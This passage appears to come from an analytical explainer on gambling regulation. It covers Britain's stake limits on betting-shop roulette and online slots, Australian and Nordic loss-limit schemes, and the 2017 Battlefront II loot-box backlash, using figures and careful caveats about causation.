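| B2 games | £1,165m | £12m | −£1,153m |
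| B3 games, all venues | £1,100m | £1,535m | +£435m |
| All machines in betting shops | £1,824m | £1,073m | −£752m |
| Online betting, bingo and casino | £5.26bn | £5.69bn | +£426m |
| Betting shops at year's end | 8,320 | 7,681 | −639 |

The first pandemic lockdown closed betting shops for the last 11 days of the second year, or 3 percent of it, which is far too little to explain a 41 percent fall in their machines' takings.

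Much of the lost B2 money probably went into B3 slots, where the increase equalled 38 percent of the B2 fall. Arcades for adults took £36 million more, part of it on the same B3 games. Online gambling is harder to judge because it was already growing. Racing Post's *Punters lose £1.8 billion on gaming machines in 12 months* put it at £4.5 billion in the year to September 2016, and it had reached £5.26 billion just before the cut, a rise of about 6.5 percent a year. At that rate it would have grown by some £340 million anyway, so about £85 million of the actual increase might be displacement.

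Added to the rise in B3, that makes about £520 million, or 45 percent of the money that customers stopped losing on B2 games. This estimate is rough. B3 slots had been growing before the cut too, so the true share could be lower. It could also be higher if online growth would otherwise have slowed, or if some roulette players turned to the National Lottery, which grew by £320 million that year.

The government forecast that £1.3 billion of the £1.8 billion customers lost on the machines each year would move to other gambling, reducing their overall losses by about £500 million. Slots made up a third of the £1.8 billion, and B2 losses in the year before the cut totalled less than £1.3 billion, so the forecast cannot have covered roulette alone. Losses on all gambling other than lotteries fell by about £480 million, close to the forecast. But if online gambling would have grown anyway, the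 cut saved customers more than forecast, perhaps £630 million.

The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that checks the government's assessments, doubted the forecast. It first judged the department's assessment "not fit for purpose," and even after revisions it wanted stronger evidence on how gamblers would behave.

### Closures and the years since

The bookmakers were right that shops would close. The number of shops had been falling by fewer than 200 a year since September 2016, and it fell by 639 in the year after the cut. This contradicts the claim in LabourList's campaign post that the closures were in line with the trend. The post blamed bookmakers for moving their customers online, where they made more profit. The shop counts are not entirely reliable. The May edition of the Gambling Commission's *Industry Statistics* (2020) gave 7,315 shops for September 2019, fewer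 than the later edition gave for the following March. The May edition also reported about 4,500 fewer jobs across the gambling industry than six months earlier.

The pandemic makes it harder to attribute later closures to the £2 stake. The number of betting shops fell by another 16 percent, to 6,462, in the year to March 2021, according to the Gambling Commission, and stood at 5,669 at the end of 2025.

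The Gambling Commission reported that losses on gambling machines of all kinds fell from £2.8 billion to £2.1 billion in the year after the cut, then rose to £2.6 billion by 2024–25. Inflation accounts for some of the rise. Adult arcades took £425 million in 2019–20. Their machines took £761 million in 2025–26, according to *UK gambling yield up 4% to £17.5bn* (Evans, 2026). *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* (Tupikova, 2026) reported that online casino games grew from £3.2 billion to £5.7 billion over the same period. The 2019 rule about roulette is unlikely to explain all of this growth, but Wardle had warned on the day of the announcement that online gambling had no limits on stakes or speed, and limits on online slots came only years later.

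These figures measure how much money customers lost, but not who lost it or whether they could afford to, so none of them isolates the effect on harm. If a thousand casual players each lost £50 less and one addicted player lost £50,000 more online, the total would not change. To measure the effect on harm, researchers would have had to start following the machines' users before the cut, asking how much they gambled elsewhere and how it affected their lives. When the limit took effect, The Independent reported that DCMS had done no work to track how gamblers changed their behavior and had no plans to start.

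## Online slots in Great Britain: banned features and stake limits

The £2 limit of 2019 did not apply online, where some slots accepted more than £100 a spin. The Gambling Commission restricted the design of online slots in 2021, and stake limits followed in 2025.

### What the regulator banned

From October 31, 2021, online slots in Great Britain could no longer have:

- autoplay, which on slots means spins that repeat without a press
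- spins faster than 2.5 seconds
- features that speed up play or suggest that the player has some control, such as the "slam stop," a button that halts the reels early but can't change the result
- split screens and other functions for playing two slots at once
- sounds or images that celebrate a loss as a win

Operators also had to show players how long they had been playing and how much they had lost overall. The Gambling Commission made permanent a May 2020 ban on "reverse withdrawals," in which customers cancel a request to cash out and gamble with the money instead.

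According to the Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* (2023), customers lost more on slots, on average, than on any other online gambling product, and features that made play more intense may have been part of the reason. But the speed limit was mild, since it still allowed 24 spins a minute and many people already played more slowly than that without using slam stops. For them, the main changes were the new on-screen information and the end of false celebrations.

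Members of the Betting and Gaming Council, the industry's trade body, had already made many of these changes under a voluntary code. This code went further than the bookmakers' code of 2013, which didn't change the speed or maximum stake of roulette. It still wasn't a market correction, because slots were growing more popular, not losing customers. The regulator held a public consultation on the bans in the summer of 2020, so the industry had reason to expect rules if it did nothing. A code that all members follow also means that none of them has to worry about a rival keeping the faster game.

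### Shorter sessions, but more of them

The Gambling Commission compared the six months before the bans with the six months after, using data from a sample of operators:

| | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per month | 32.6m | 39.2m |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Total spins | 35.6bn | 36.5bn |
| Spins with a stake above £2 | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Active accounts losing more than £200 in a month | 10.3% | 10.0% |
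| Active accounts losing more than £1,000 in a month | 1.9% | 1.7% |

The regulator concluded that play had become less intense, and the average session did fall from about 182 spins to 155. But the number of sessions rose by a fifth, so the total number of spins rose by 2.5 percent and the number of sessions lasting more than an hour rose by about 6 percent. Operators' revenue from slots also rose. Someone who switched from playing for 70 minutes on Saturday to playing for 40 minutes on both Saturday and Sunday would reduce the number of sessions lasting more than an hour while gambling more.

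Bets at high stakes fell the most, from 396,442 bets of more than £100 in the first period to 174,943 in the second. The bans probably don't explain much of this drop, since none of them limited stakes. Some operators had started to set their own maximum stakes, and the Gambling Commission acknowledged that these limits could have affected the figures.

The regulator also used online surveys of about 2,000 adults each, roughly 300 of whom had played online slots in the past year. The share of these players who said they spent more time on slots than they intended was 42 percent in September 2021 and 37 percent in March 2022, a difference too small to rule out chance. The share who reported a recent binge was 33 percent both times. Among people who had played in the past four weeks, the share who at least sometimes spent more than they could afford to lose fell from 56 to 48 percent.

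Players did not seem to miss the banned features. Before the bans, two-thirds said they enjoyed online slots, and in March 2022, 73 percent did. Complaints about the changes made up only 0.17 percent of calls to the Gambling Commission's contact center over 12 months, and most were about the loss of autoplay. Some of those callers mentioned "auto clickers," which press the button for the player, as autoplay did. Few unhappy players would think of calling a regulator, but if the features had been a large part of the appeal, people would probably have enjoyed the games less or played less.

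It is hard to say how much of this the bans caused. They all took effect at once, with no comparison group, during a pandemic that changed how and where people gambled. Operators were also contacting more customers whose play looked risky. The comparison is between mostly summer months and mostly winter ones. Some players in the "before" period were already using games changed under the voluntary code, which would make the bans look weaker than they were, although the voluntary stake caps would make them look stronger. Since the survey covered anyone who had played in the past 12 months, some who answered in March 2022 may have been describing games they played before the bans.

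There is even less evidence on harm. In a 2018 health survey, 8.5 percent of people in England who gambled online on slots, casino games or bingo were problem gamblers. The 2021 survey used a different method, so its results can't show whether that share has changed.

### A £5 limit, and £2 for young adults

The bans did not limit stakes. In April 2023 the government proposed a maximum stake for online slots in a gambling policy paper containing more than 60 measures. Meanwhile, the Gambling Commission planned to extend its design rules beyond slots, and rules for other online casino games followed in January 2025.

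The £5 limit per spin took effect on April 9, 2025, and a £2 limit for people aged 18 to 24 followed on May 21. Operators that couldn't reliably tell which customers were under 25 would have to apply the £2 limit to everyone, according to DCMS's *Government response to consultation*.

The house edge differs from game to game. If it is 5 percent, the most that players can expect to lose in an hour at full speed is:

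- at £5 a spin: 5 × 1,440 × 0.05 = £360
- at £2 a spin: 2 × 1,440 × 0.05 = £144

The first figure is about three-quarters of the £486 an hour that roulette at £100 a spin could cost in a betting shop before 2019. Without the stake limit, someone staking £100 a spin on the same slot would lose an average of £7,200 an hour.

Hardly anyone plays like that. In early 2026, the average online slots session lasted 15 minutes and had 124 spins, or about one every seven seconds. The average loss was £3.82, or about £15 an hour and 3p a spin. With a 5 percent edge, that implies an average stake of about 62p. So the limit directly affects only a small share of spins, but those spins can involve a lot of money. A £20 spin costs the player £1 on average, as much as 32 average spins.

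The limit should therefore be judged mainly by its effect on people who were staking above it. The UK government's *Online Slots Stake Limit Impact Assessment* includes a similar test: whether the average loss per session falls among people at risk of gambling harm. The government also hoped that fewer people would name online slots as their main problem when they sought treatment.

### The first year under the limits

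The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) compares January to March 2026 with the same months of 2025, before the stake limits took effect. Some figures below are calculated from the monthly tables in the Commission's *Gambling business data on gambling to March 2026* (2026), which cover the biggest operators, who hold about 70 percent of the online market.

| Online slots | January–March 2025 | January–March 2026 | Change |
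|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' losses (GGY) | £689m | £773m | +12% |
| Spins | 23.4bn | 25.1bn | +7% |
| Active accounts, monthly average | 4.5m | 4.8m | +6% |
| Sessions | 172m | 202m | +18% |
| Loss per session | £4.01 | £3.82 | −5% |
| Spins per session | 136 | 124 | −9% |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 5.9% | 4.4% | −1.5 points |
| Loss per spin | 2.94p | 3.08p | +5% |
| Loss per active account per month | £50.57 | £53.59 | +6% |

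Customers lost 5 percent less per session, but the number of sessions rose 18 percent, so total losses rose 12 percent. Part of the increase in sessions came from new or returning players. The rest came from more frequent play, as the average account went from 12.6 sessions a month to 14.

Some of those extra sessions may not reflect more play. The Gambling Commission warned that several operators had changed how they measured session length during the year, which affects comparisons of the number of sessions, their average length and the share longer than an hour. It did not explain what the operators had changed. Suppose a player takes a short break halfway through a 70-minute visit and loses £8 in all. If the old method counts one session and the new method counts two, the same visit now produces twice as many sessions, half the loss per session and no session longer than an hour.

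According to the Gambling Commission, the number of sessions lasting more than an hour fell by almost a quarter, from 3.66 million in March 2025 to 2.80 million in April, while the total number of sessions barely changed. Some operators changed their method of measuring sessions in the same quarter, so the published totals can't be used to determine how much of the drop, if any, was due to the new stake limit. The limit could have had an effect, since the A$1 limit tested in Australian venues did shorten play.

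Figures that don't depend on where one session ends and the next begins are safer to rely on. The number of spins and the loss per spin rose. The loss per account also rose slightly, though inflation would account for some of the increase. Multiplying sessions by their average length gives about three and a half hours of play a month per active account in both years, but the averages are rounded to the nearest minute and the new methods may have changed what counts as playing time.

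January to March was a typical quarter. According to the Gambling Commission, slots losses were 14 percent higher than a year earlier in the first three months under the limits, 9 percent higher in July to September, and 10 percent higher in October to December, when they reached a record £788 million. Over the whole year, customers of these operators lost about £3.05 billion on slots, roughly 11 percent more than the year before. Tupikova reported a similar pattern for the whole market, with losses on online casino games, including slots, growing by 14.8 percent and losses on online betting falling by 6.6 percent.

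Oddly, the average loss per spin rose after the government banned the highest-stake spins. Players already betting below the limit may have raised their stakes, or operators may have offered games with a larger house edge. Changes in free bets and bonuses, which these figures may include, could also have contributed. The monthly tables aren't broken down by stake size, so they can't be used to determine the cause.

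The figures also can't show how much customers would have lost without the limits. If slots losses would otherwise have grown by 18 percent in a year, the limits saved customers about £40 million in the first quarter of 2026. If losses would otherwise have grown by 12 percent, the limits saved nothing overall, though some customers with heavy losses may still have lost less.

### Where high stakes could go

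The £5 limit applies only to slots, so online customers who want to bet £50 at a time can switch to roulette on the same site. Betting-shop players could make the opposite switch, from roulette to slots, after 2019.

There is weak evidence that some big bettors switched from slots to games such as roulette. The Gambling Commission groups roulette with other non-slots games, and losses on this group rose by 11 percent in the year to early 2026, while the number of active accounts fell slightly. The average loss per account therefore rose by about 12 percent, twice the increase on slots. A few big bettors switching from slots would produce that pattern, but so would many other things, and the group's total losses grew no faster than those on slots.

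Customers do not seem to have gone back to the betting shops, where losses on machines were flat at £276 million for the quarter. A maximum stake can also be a poor guide to ordinary play. Customers using the shop machines could stake no more than £2 a spin, but they lost about 9p a spin, three times as much as online slots players.

### The missing evaluation

DCMS and the Gambling Commission commissioned the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) to evaluate the 2023 reforms, including the stake limits. Sutcliffe (2026), the Gambling Commission official in charge of the evaluation, reported in the post *Evaluation update* that it was on track in early 2026 to produce findings by the end of the year. No report had appeared as of December 4, 2026.

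The evaluation could answer some questions that the totals leave open. The researchers have surveyed more than 5,000 people who gamble and plan to repeat the survey. They have also interviewed gamblers, asked young ones to keep diaries and arranged for several operators to share data. With data on individual customers, they could check whether people who used to stake more than £5 now lose less or have moved to another game. But to apply the government's main test, the loss per session, they would first have to correct for changes in how operators count sessions.

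Later figures will be harder to compare. *Closing the chapter on COVID* (Grewal, 2026) explains that the Gambling Commission stopped publishing its monthly operator data in May 2026 because it overlapped with the quarterly statistics operators must now supply. The tax on online gaming also rose from 21 to 40 percent of operators' takings in April 2026 (LBC, *Ladbrokes owner Entain beats expectations after World Cup boost*, 2026). Operators could try to recover the money by cutting bonuses or offering games that pay back less, and either would change how much customers lose.

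So far, the higher tax has not stopped the growth. Customers lost £1.61 billion on online casino games of all kinds between April and June 2026, up from £1.49 billion in the previous quarter, according to *UK gambling yield reaches £4.7 billion as betting premises numbers fall* (Evans, 2026).

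## Loss limits on gambling machines: voluntary and mandatory

A stake limit slows a player's losses but does not cap them, because she can play for longer. Pre-commitment adds a cap by having the player set a limit on her losses or time before she starts. When she reaches it, the machine either reminds her or stops her. This should suit a present-biased gambler, because she can decide before the temptation is close. But most schemes have left players an easy way around the limit.

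### How a limit leaks

Suppose a player sets a loss limit of A$100 before an evening of gambling, then reaches it. If the scheme is voluntary, she can remove her card and keep playing the same machine with cash. If the limit is advisory, she can dismiss a message and continue. A binding limit stops her, but she can switch machines if it covers only one machine, or go to another venue if it covers only one venue. She may also be able to raise the limit immediately or borrow a friend's card.

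If a gambler gets around her A$100 limit and loses A$60 an hour for two more hours, she loses A$220 in total. She needs only one way around the limit, so a scheme that blocks most of them may save her nothing. Gamblers were getting around their own limits long before player cards existed. *Pre-commitment systems for electronic gambling machines*, from the Australian Institute of Family Studies, describes people who left their bank cards at home and then kept going back for more money.

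The player can choose the amount of the limit herself, the system can set a default that she can change, or the government can set a maximum. If she had chosen A$1,000, the limit would have made no difference that evening, even on a system she couldn't get around.

Real schemes have combined these choices in different ways:

| Scheme | Must players use a card or account? | Must they have a loss limit? | Where it applies |
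|---|---|---|---|
| YourPlay in Victoria's pubs and clubs | No | No, and they can play past it | Whole state |
| New South Wales digital wallet, 2024 | No | No | 14 venues |
| Nova Scotia, 2012–2014 | Yes | No | Whole province |
| Crown Melbourne, since December 2023 | Yes | Yes, of their own choosing | One casino |
| Norway's new machines, from 2009 | Yes | Yes, with a national maximum | Whole country |

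### Voluntary cards in Australia

In December 2015, Victoria became the first Australian state to put a pre-commitment system on all its machines. Players could get a YourPlay card, set limits and track their spending. Those who reached a limit saw a message but could dismiss it and keep playing, although they stopped earning loyalty points if the card was also a loyalty card.

Almost nobody used YourPlay. Whetton, O'Neil and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of YourPlay*, found that sessions using a YourPlay card made up 0.01 percent of turnover in pubs and clubs in 2017–18, or A$1 in every A$10,000 staked. In 170 pubs and clubs, YourPlay turnover for the year was zero. They thought 1 to 5 percent of turnover should have been achievable, judging by other voluntary schemes.

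The venues were part of the reason. Researchers posing as customers tried to sign up for YourPlay on 157 visits and failed on 119. They got no card on 58 visits, only a loyalty card on 30, and a card that didn't work on 31. The law required venues to offer YourPlay to anyone joining a loyalty scheme, but staff did so on only 31 percent of visits, and on ten visits they discouraged the researcher from joining. Many staff didn't know how to issue a card. Whetton and colleagues leave open how much of this was deliberate, but a pub that trained its staff to promote the card well would have been spending money to reduce its own income.

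The scheme cost A$57.1 million over five years. About a quarter of the cardholders surveyed said it made their limits easier to keep, and a similar share said they were more aware of what they spent. Whetton and colleagues estimated that it cost about A$1,160 for each gambler whose gambling did at least somewhat less harm, and considered this poor value.

New South Wales tested a digital wallet from March to September 2024. Customers at 14 venues with a total of 2,388 machines could use an app or card to move money from a bank account to a machine, and could choose to set limits. They could also still use cash. According to the Independent Panel on Gaming Reform's *Evaluation of the NSW Digital Gaming Wallet Trial 2024*, 162 people had signed up by the end of August, but most of them worked in the industry and only 14 were genuine, active users. Nine of the 14 set a limit, and the average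 was about A$300 a day and three and a half hours.

An earlier trial in the same state did no better. Liquor & Gaming NSW's *small scale evaluation of a digital card app trial* reports that the venue and the manufacturer recruited 20 players and that ten of them used the card or app.

Some people who chose limits spent less. In a trial in Queensland, 18 of 64 card users set one, and their average spending fell from A$64 to A$39, while spending by the other card users barely changed. In South Australia, turnover fell by 32 percent among players who opted into one scheme, and by 56 percent among high-risk players. AIFS treats such results as evidence that the tools help. They may, but people often set a limit after an unusually bad month, and many would have lost less the next month anyway.

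Other trials had worse results. At a second Queensland club, 30 of the 45 people who set a daily limit went over it. At two South Australian venues, fewer than 2 percent of users set a spending limit. Nine of the people who set one exceeded it, and six of those nine never used the feature again.

### Deposit limits online

Gambling sites can offer limits more easily than pubs can, because customers already have accounts and don't need to ask bar staff for a card. Even so, uptake is usually low. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes a study of almost 50,000 online gamblers in which 1.31 percent chose to set a limit. In another study, Heirene and Gainsbury sent messages about deposit limits to customers of Australian betting sites. Of those who got a message, 0.71 percent set a limit, compared with 0.08 percent of those who didn't. That is a ninefold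 increase, but it amounts to about 63 more people with limits for every 10,000 messages sent.

Gamblers tend to see these tools as meant for people who already have a problem, according to the same review. Players in the New South Wales trial agreed, and thought limits were suitable for others but unnecessary for themselves.

A prompt at the right moment can raise uptake much further. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) reports a randomized trial on a publicly governed gambling site in the Åland Islands, a self-governing region of Finland. The site asked some new customers to set a deposit limit while they registered, some just before their first deposit and some just after it. A control group got no prompt but could find the tool in a menu. The analysis covered 90 days of gambling by 4,328 customers who mainly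 played slots.

In the control group, 6.5 percent set a limit, compared with 45 percent of customers prompted at registration, 39 percent of those prompted before their first deposit and 22 percent of those prompted after it. But the prompted customers did not lose significantly less money than the control group, and neither did the most active tenth of them.

The limits were probably too loose to have much effect. The median limit was around €50 a week, and the median customer gambled on only three days out of 90, so many people would never have reached theirs. Those who did saw a message with a link for changing the limit, although an increase took seven days to take effect. About a third of limit-setters raised or removed their limits. Customers could also open an account on another site. The trial is therefore good evidence against relying on prompts for self-chosen, removable limits,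 but it didn't test a compulsory cap.

The trial also shows why studies that compare people who set limits with people who don't can mislead. In the control group, customers who set a limit and kept it lost more than those who set none, which on its own makes limits look harmful. But among customers prompted at registration, those who kept a limit lost less than those who set none, which makes limits look protective.

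The difference probably comes from who set the limits. Customers who aren't prompted to set one are most likely to look for the tool after losing more than they meant to. When the registration form includes a box for a limit, cautious people who were never going to lose much fill it in too. In *Limit-setting in online gambling*, Marionneau, Luoma and colleagues (2025) likewise report that people with gambling problems are more likely to set voluntary limits and choose higher ones.

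Loss limits seem to work better when gamblers cannot exceed them. Marionneau and colleagues cite Canadian tracking data in which gamblers who set binding limits cut their spending more than those who set non-binding ones. But people who choose a binding limit may also be more determined to cut down.

Online gamblers who reach their limit on one site can move to another, much as gamblers in a venue can move to the next machine. Belgium caps deposits at €200 a week per operator, so a customer with accounts at five operators can deposit €1,000 a week. Germany caps deposits at €1,000 a month across all licensed operators. It was the only one of the 30 European countries that Marionneau and colleagues reviewed with a limit that applied across companies. Finland and Norway had less need of such a limit because state monopolies ran their online gambling.

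### Norway and Nova Scotia

Norway made loss limits on slot machines harder to avoid by first banning the machines completely in July 2007. A smaller number of modified machines later returned, run by the state-owned operator. Every player had to use a card, and national caps limited losses to 400 kroner a day, with a monthly maximum.

According to research by Lund that AIFS cites, players lost less after the new machines arrived, and calls to gambling helplines fell substantially. The drop in calls is some evidence that most of the heaviest players did not move to other games and get into just as much trouble. But someone losing money on a foreign website may not think of calling a Norwegian helpline.

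Lund's work can't show how much the loss limit contributed, because Norway also changed the number of machines, their owner and their design, and kept players away from slot machines for a time. The assessment appeared in 2009, the year the new system started, so it doesn't cover later years.

Nova Scotia, in Canada, introduced a voluntary card called MyPlay in 2010 and made it compulsory two years later, but setting a limit remained optional. To make enrollment quick, the province did not ask for identification. Players signed up repeatedly or used several cards, so they could keep gambling after reaching a limit on one. The Drop's *VIC GOVT HALTS MANDATORY PRE-COMMITMENT LIMITS AT CROWN* reports that players also shared cards.

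The province switched the system off in 2014 under pressure from gambling operators. AIFS lists complaints that revenue was falling because fewer people gambled and that the system did not seem to reduce harm. Revenue could have fallen without reducing harm if the card put off casual players while heavy players worked around it. The repeal is therefore poor evidence against a system with one account per person and a limit that players cannot get around.

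### Crown Melbourne and Star Sydney

Two large Australian casinos now make players use cards. The Drop quotes Raymond Finkelstein, the commissioner who investigated Crown, as recommending a "full, mandatory, binding" system for Australian residents on the casino's machines. Since December 14, 2023, everyone who uses a machine at Crown Melbourne has had to show identification, get a card, and set limits on time and losses. Players who reach a limit can't use the casino's machines for 24 hours or seven days, depending on the period they chose, according to the Premier of Victoria's *Keeping Patrons Safe From Gambling Harm* (2023). Nobody may play for more than 36 hours in a week.

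VGCCC's *Crown Melbourne censured* (2025), a notice from the state's gambling regulator, says that in roughly the first seven months, 22 customers kept playing after reaching their limits. Another ten used cards linked to accounts that were not in their legal names. The regulator considered the breaches isolated and formally reprimanded the casino. Twenty-two people is a small number for a casino with some 2,600 machines, and a few failures don't show that binding limits can't work, but some of the problems seen in voluntary schemes also occurred in this compulsory one.

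The more important weakness is that a player whom Crown locks out until the next day can go to a pub and play with cash. To learn whether Crown's customers lost less overall, researchers would need to know how much they lost elsewhere. The clubs had their own reasons for wanting to see the results. In August 2025, Club Management reported a call from the clubs' side for the government to release its evaluation of card play at Crown.

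Star Sydney has required cards on its machines since October 2024, when a cash limit of A$5,000 a day also took effect. The company puts the effect at a 20 percent fall in average daily revenue since then (Morrissey, 2026, *Star Entertainment posts $8m loss in fourth quarter*).

Much of that 20 percent drop in revenue may be due to the cash limit rather than pre-commitment. Some big gamblers like to bring cash, and so do money launderers, whose departure would cut revenue without protecting anyone from a gambling problem. Star was also operating under a suspended license. Some of the lost revenue may have gone to the city's clubs and pubs, where players still don't need a card. Morrissey reports that takings from Star's machines have recently been growing again, while its table games have been weak.

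### Governments hesitate

Victoria passed a law to introduce carded play on gambling machines in its pubs and clubs, and planned a trial for mid-2025. It postponed the trial, partly to consult the industry further, according to Senet's *Victorian Parliament passes new pre-commitment and carded play legislation*. The trial began in September 2025 in 43 venues in Greater Dandenong, Monash and Ballarat, and was due to run until November. Players had to use a YourPlay card, but setting a loss limit was optional.

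The Alliance for Gambling Reform, a campaign group, had supported the trial but then withdrew. Dandenong Star Journal's *Gaming Minister defends ‘robust’ pokies trial* (2025) quotes the group as saying the trial would be a "complete waste of time" without compulsory limits. The minister, Enver Erdogan, replied that the government had always intended to proceed in phases.

In October, Katherine Copsey, a member of the state's upper house, asked Erdogan whether the industry had pushed for the change. He said his department had consulted all 43 venues and their representative bodies about the settings (Parliament of Victoria, *Gambling harm*, 2025), but did not say what they had asked for.

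A trial of cards alone can show whether staff and customers cope with them, but not how compulsory limits would affect losses. By late 2026 the government had apparently neither published an evaluation nor decided whether to require cards across the state. It has kept the option open, though. A new contract to monitor the state's machines starts in August 2027 and includes a pre-commitment system covering about 26,300 of them as well as those at the casino, according to Dnews' *Η Bally’s Intralot εξασφαλίζει 15ετή άδεια εποπτείας παιγνιομηχανών στη Βικτώρια*. The government also gave Crown two more years to extend card play beyond the machines, after the company warned of job losses (Focus Gaming News' *Crown Melbourne receives extension on deadline to implement carded play* (2025)).

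Tasmania got further, at least in planning. In 2022 its gambling regulator recommended a compulsory card for every machine in the state, and the government drew up a scheme with loss limits and breaks in play. It also hired Deloitte Access Economics to model the effects.

Deloitte's study, the Department of State Growth's *Social and Economic Impact of Electronic Gaming Machine (EGM) Reform* (2025), describes two opposing effects. Paying by card makes it easier to lose money, because the player no longer has to fetch cash or watch it disappear. Loss limits reduce losses, and in the model their effect is much larger. Machine players' total gambling losses are projected to fall by 23 to 46 percent, even after allowing for money they move to other gambling.

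These results are projections based on assumptions about how players would behave, which Deloitte drew from small Australian trials, published research and the experience of countries such as Norway. The study is more useful for showing what would follow if limits do work. In its central scenario, the machine and hospitality industries lose A$395 million in economic output by 2030, while the rest of the economy gains A$625 million because people spend their money on other things and miss less work. Pub owners can see what the card would cost them, but a shopkeeper who would gain a few customers is unlikely to lobby for it.

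In *Deloitte Report Backs Mandatory Pokies Card* (Bayley, 2026), published in January, the state's Greens attacked the government for abandoning the card. According to critics in Tasmanian Times (2026), the government's alternative included cash machines in venues and a system that pays players with tickets they can use in other machines. If Deloitte is right about cashless play, tickets without limits could increase losses.

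New South Wales has also not made loss limits compulsory. Biometric Update's *NSW introduces facial recognition at gambling venues for statewide exclusion register* reports a plan to phase in player accounts over two years while still letting people use cash. From 2028, facial recognition at the doors of gaming rooms will enforce a statewide register of people banned at their own or their family's request.

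The Australian Capital Territory may go further. In October 2026, its government introduced a bill that would require every machine player to hold a verified account and set a loss limit (Tupikova, 2026, *ACT Bill Would Make Pokies Cashless and Ban ATMs at Venues*). New South Wales surrounds the territory, so a player who reached her limit could still drive across the border to keep playing.

### Privacy, displacement and high limits

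Many players don't want a government or a club to know how much they gamble. In New South Wales, most of the players interviewed opposed a compulsory wallet, and the evaluation found that frequent gamblers were the most likely to resist because they feared tracking and control. Some said they would rather stop playing. The loss of privacy is a real drawback, especially for people who gamble within their means. But players who use loyalty cards already let clubs record their play, and Nova Scotia's experience suggests that a fully anonymous card is hard to combine with an effective limit. The system has to recognize returning players to enforce a limit, though a government can restrict who sees their records.

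Signing up may also not be worth the effort for tourists or people who play twice a year, and older players may struggle with an app. Deloitte expects some occasional players to give up for this reason. Lower revenue could therefore make a compulsory card look successful partly because the card drove away people who had no gambling problem.

The industry mainly warns that players will move online, including to illegal sites. In the New South Wales evaluation, industry representatives pointed out that many people gambled online during the pandemic lockdowns. Advisers who work with problem gamblers replied that most returned to the machines afterward. Both sides offered predictions, not measurements. Some displacement is likely, but it need not cancel the benefit. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools* cites research in which many people excluded from casinos went to casinos in neighboring jurisdictions.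 When Britain cut the stake on betting-shop roulette, however, less than half of the money that players stopped losing seems to have moved to other gambling.

Better evidence supports the worry that players set their limits too high. The New South Wales users set an average limit of A$300 a day, which would allow someone who played twice a week to lose more than A$30,000 a year. According to Marionneau and colleagues, some European operators have let customers choose limits of millions of euros a month where no law caps the limit. A limit that high has almost no practical effect, even if setting one is compulsory.

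A legal maximum solves this only if it is low enough. Finland caps losses on fast online games at €500 a day and €2,000 a month, which still allows €24,000 a year. Norway caps losses on online casino games at 7,500 kroner (about €640) a month. Many people would be in serious difficulty well before they reached either limit. But a small group of heavy players accounts for so much of the money lost that even a cap most customers never reach could noticeably reduce total losses.

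## The 2017 revolt against loot boxes in Star Wars Battlefront II

In November 2017, video game players organized against loot boxes in Star Wars Battlefront II. Within five days, Electronic Arts (EA), one of the largest game publishers, stopped selling them. Gamblers, by contrast, rarely organized against the machines they played, and governments forced most of the lasting changes in gambling.

### Crates, cards and heroes

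Battlefront II is an online shooter in which players fight as soldiers, pilots and heroes from the Star Wars films. In the original version, players earned credits from matches and could spend them on loot boxes, which the game called crates. They could also buy crates with crystals, a second currency sold for real money. A crate held a random selection of Star Cards, which gave a character new abilities or better statistics, and parts for upgrading the cards. Someone who spent enough on crates could therefore enter a match better equipped than an equally good player who had only bought the game.

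Players also had to unlock the most famous characters. Luke Skywalker and Darth Vader cost 60,000 credits each, and Leia and Chewbacca cost 40,000, according to Kotaku's *Unlocking Heroes In Star Wars Battlefront II Could Take A Long Time*. Players could pay to get them sooner by buying crystals, spending them on crates and collecting the credits that the game gave for duplicate cards. By one player's figures, someone who already owned every card would get about 600 credits from a 92-cent crate, so Vader would cost about $92. A newer player, with fewer duplicates, would probably pay more.

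### How players got 40 hours and $2,100

Subscribers to EA's game service could play Battlefront II for up to ten hours before its release, and some tracked how quickly they earned credits. A Reddit user called TheHotterPotato recorded 24 matches in a spreadsheet, according to *Unlocking a Hero in 'Star Wars Battlefront II' Takes Almost Two Days*. The average match lasted 11 minutes and 9 seconds and earned 275 credits. At that rate, unlocking Darth Vader would take about 218 matches, or 40 hours.

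Wccftech's *EA Dev Says 40 Hours Estimate To Unlock Battlefront II Heroes Is* reported that an EA developer called this estimate highly inaccurate. The estimate left out the credits that players got for completing challenges, which would let them unlock a first hero sooner. But Kotaku's writer, who earned credits at about the same rate, noted that the challenges were limited. For a player who had completed them all, 40 hours was a fair estimate.

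A second estimate was much larger. TechSpot credited it to Soeren Kamper of the site Star Wars Gaming, and a forum copy, *It will take 4,528 hours of gameplay (or $2100) to unlock all*, gives the working. Kamper assumed that a crate cost 2,200 credits or 110 crystals, and that it contained 50 upgrade parts and 600 credits' worth of duplicates. After subtracting the duplicates, he treated the price as 1,600 credits or 80 crystals:

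- 324 cards × 480 parts each = 155,520 parts
- 155,520 parts ÷ 50 parts per crate = about 3,111 crates
- 3,111 crates × 1,600 credits ÷ 1,100 credits an hour = about 4,525 hours (Kamper rounded at each step and got 4,528)
- 3,111 crates × 80 crystals = 248,880 crystals, or $2,100 if bought in $100 packs

The headline referred to all the game's content, but Kamper had only calculated what it would take to upgrade every card from level 3 to level 4. He left out the time needed to reach level 3 and unlock the heroes, which made the total too low, and the free daily crates, which made it too high. He also used a rate of 1,100 credits an hour, while TheHotterPotato's rate of about 1,500 would have given about 3,300 hours. Few people would want every card, but upgrading the cards of a single trooper class still took 238 hours by Kamper's method.

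### Five days in November

On Sunday, November 12, a Reddit user started a thread titled "Seriously? I paid $80 to have Vader locked?" EA's community team replied that the aim was to give players "a sense of pride and accomplishment." By mid-morning on Monday, the reply had a score (upvotes minus downvotes) of −306,000, according to Fortune (2017). The previous record low on Reddit was −24,333, according to Kotaku Australia. Later that week, The A.V. Club's *Battlefront II’s unforgivable sin is fucking with Star Wars fans’ nostalgia* reported nearly 700,000 dislikes.

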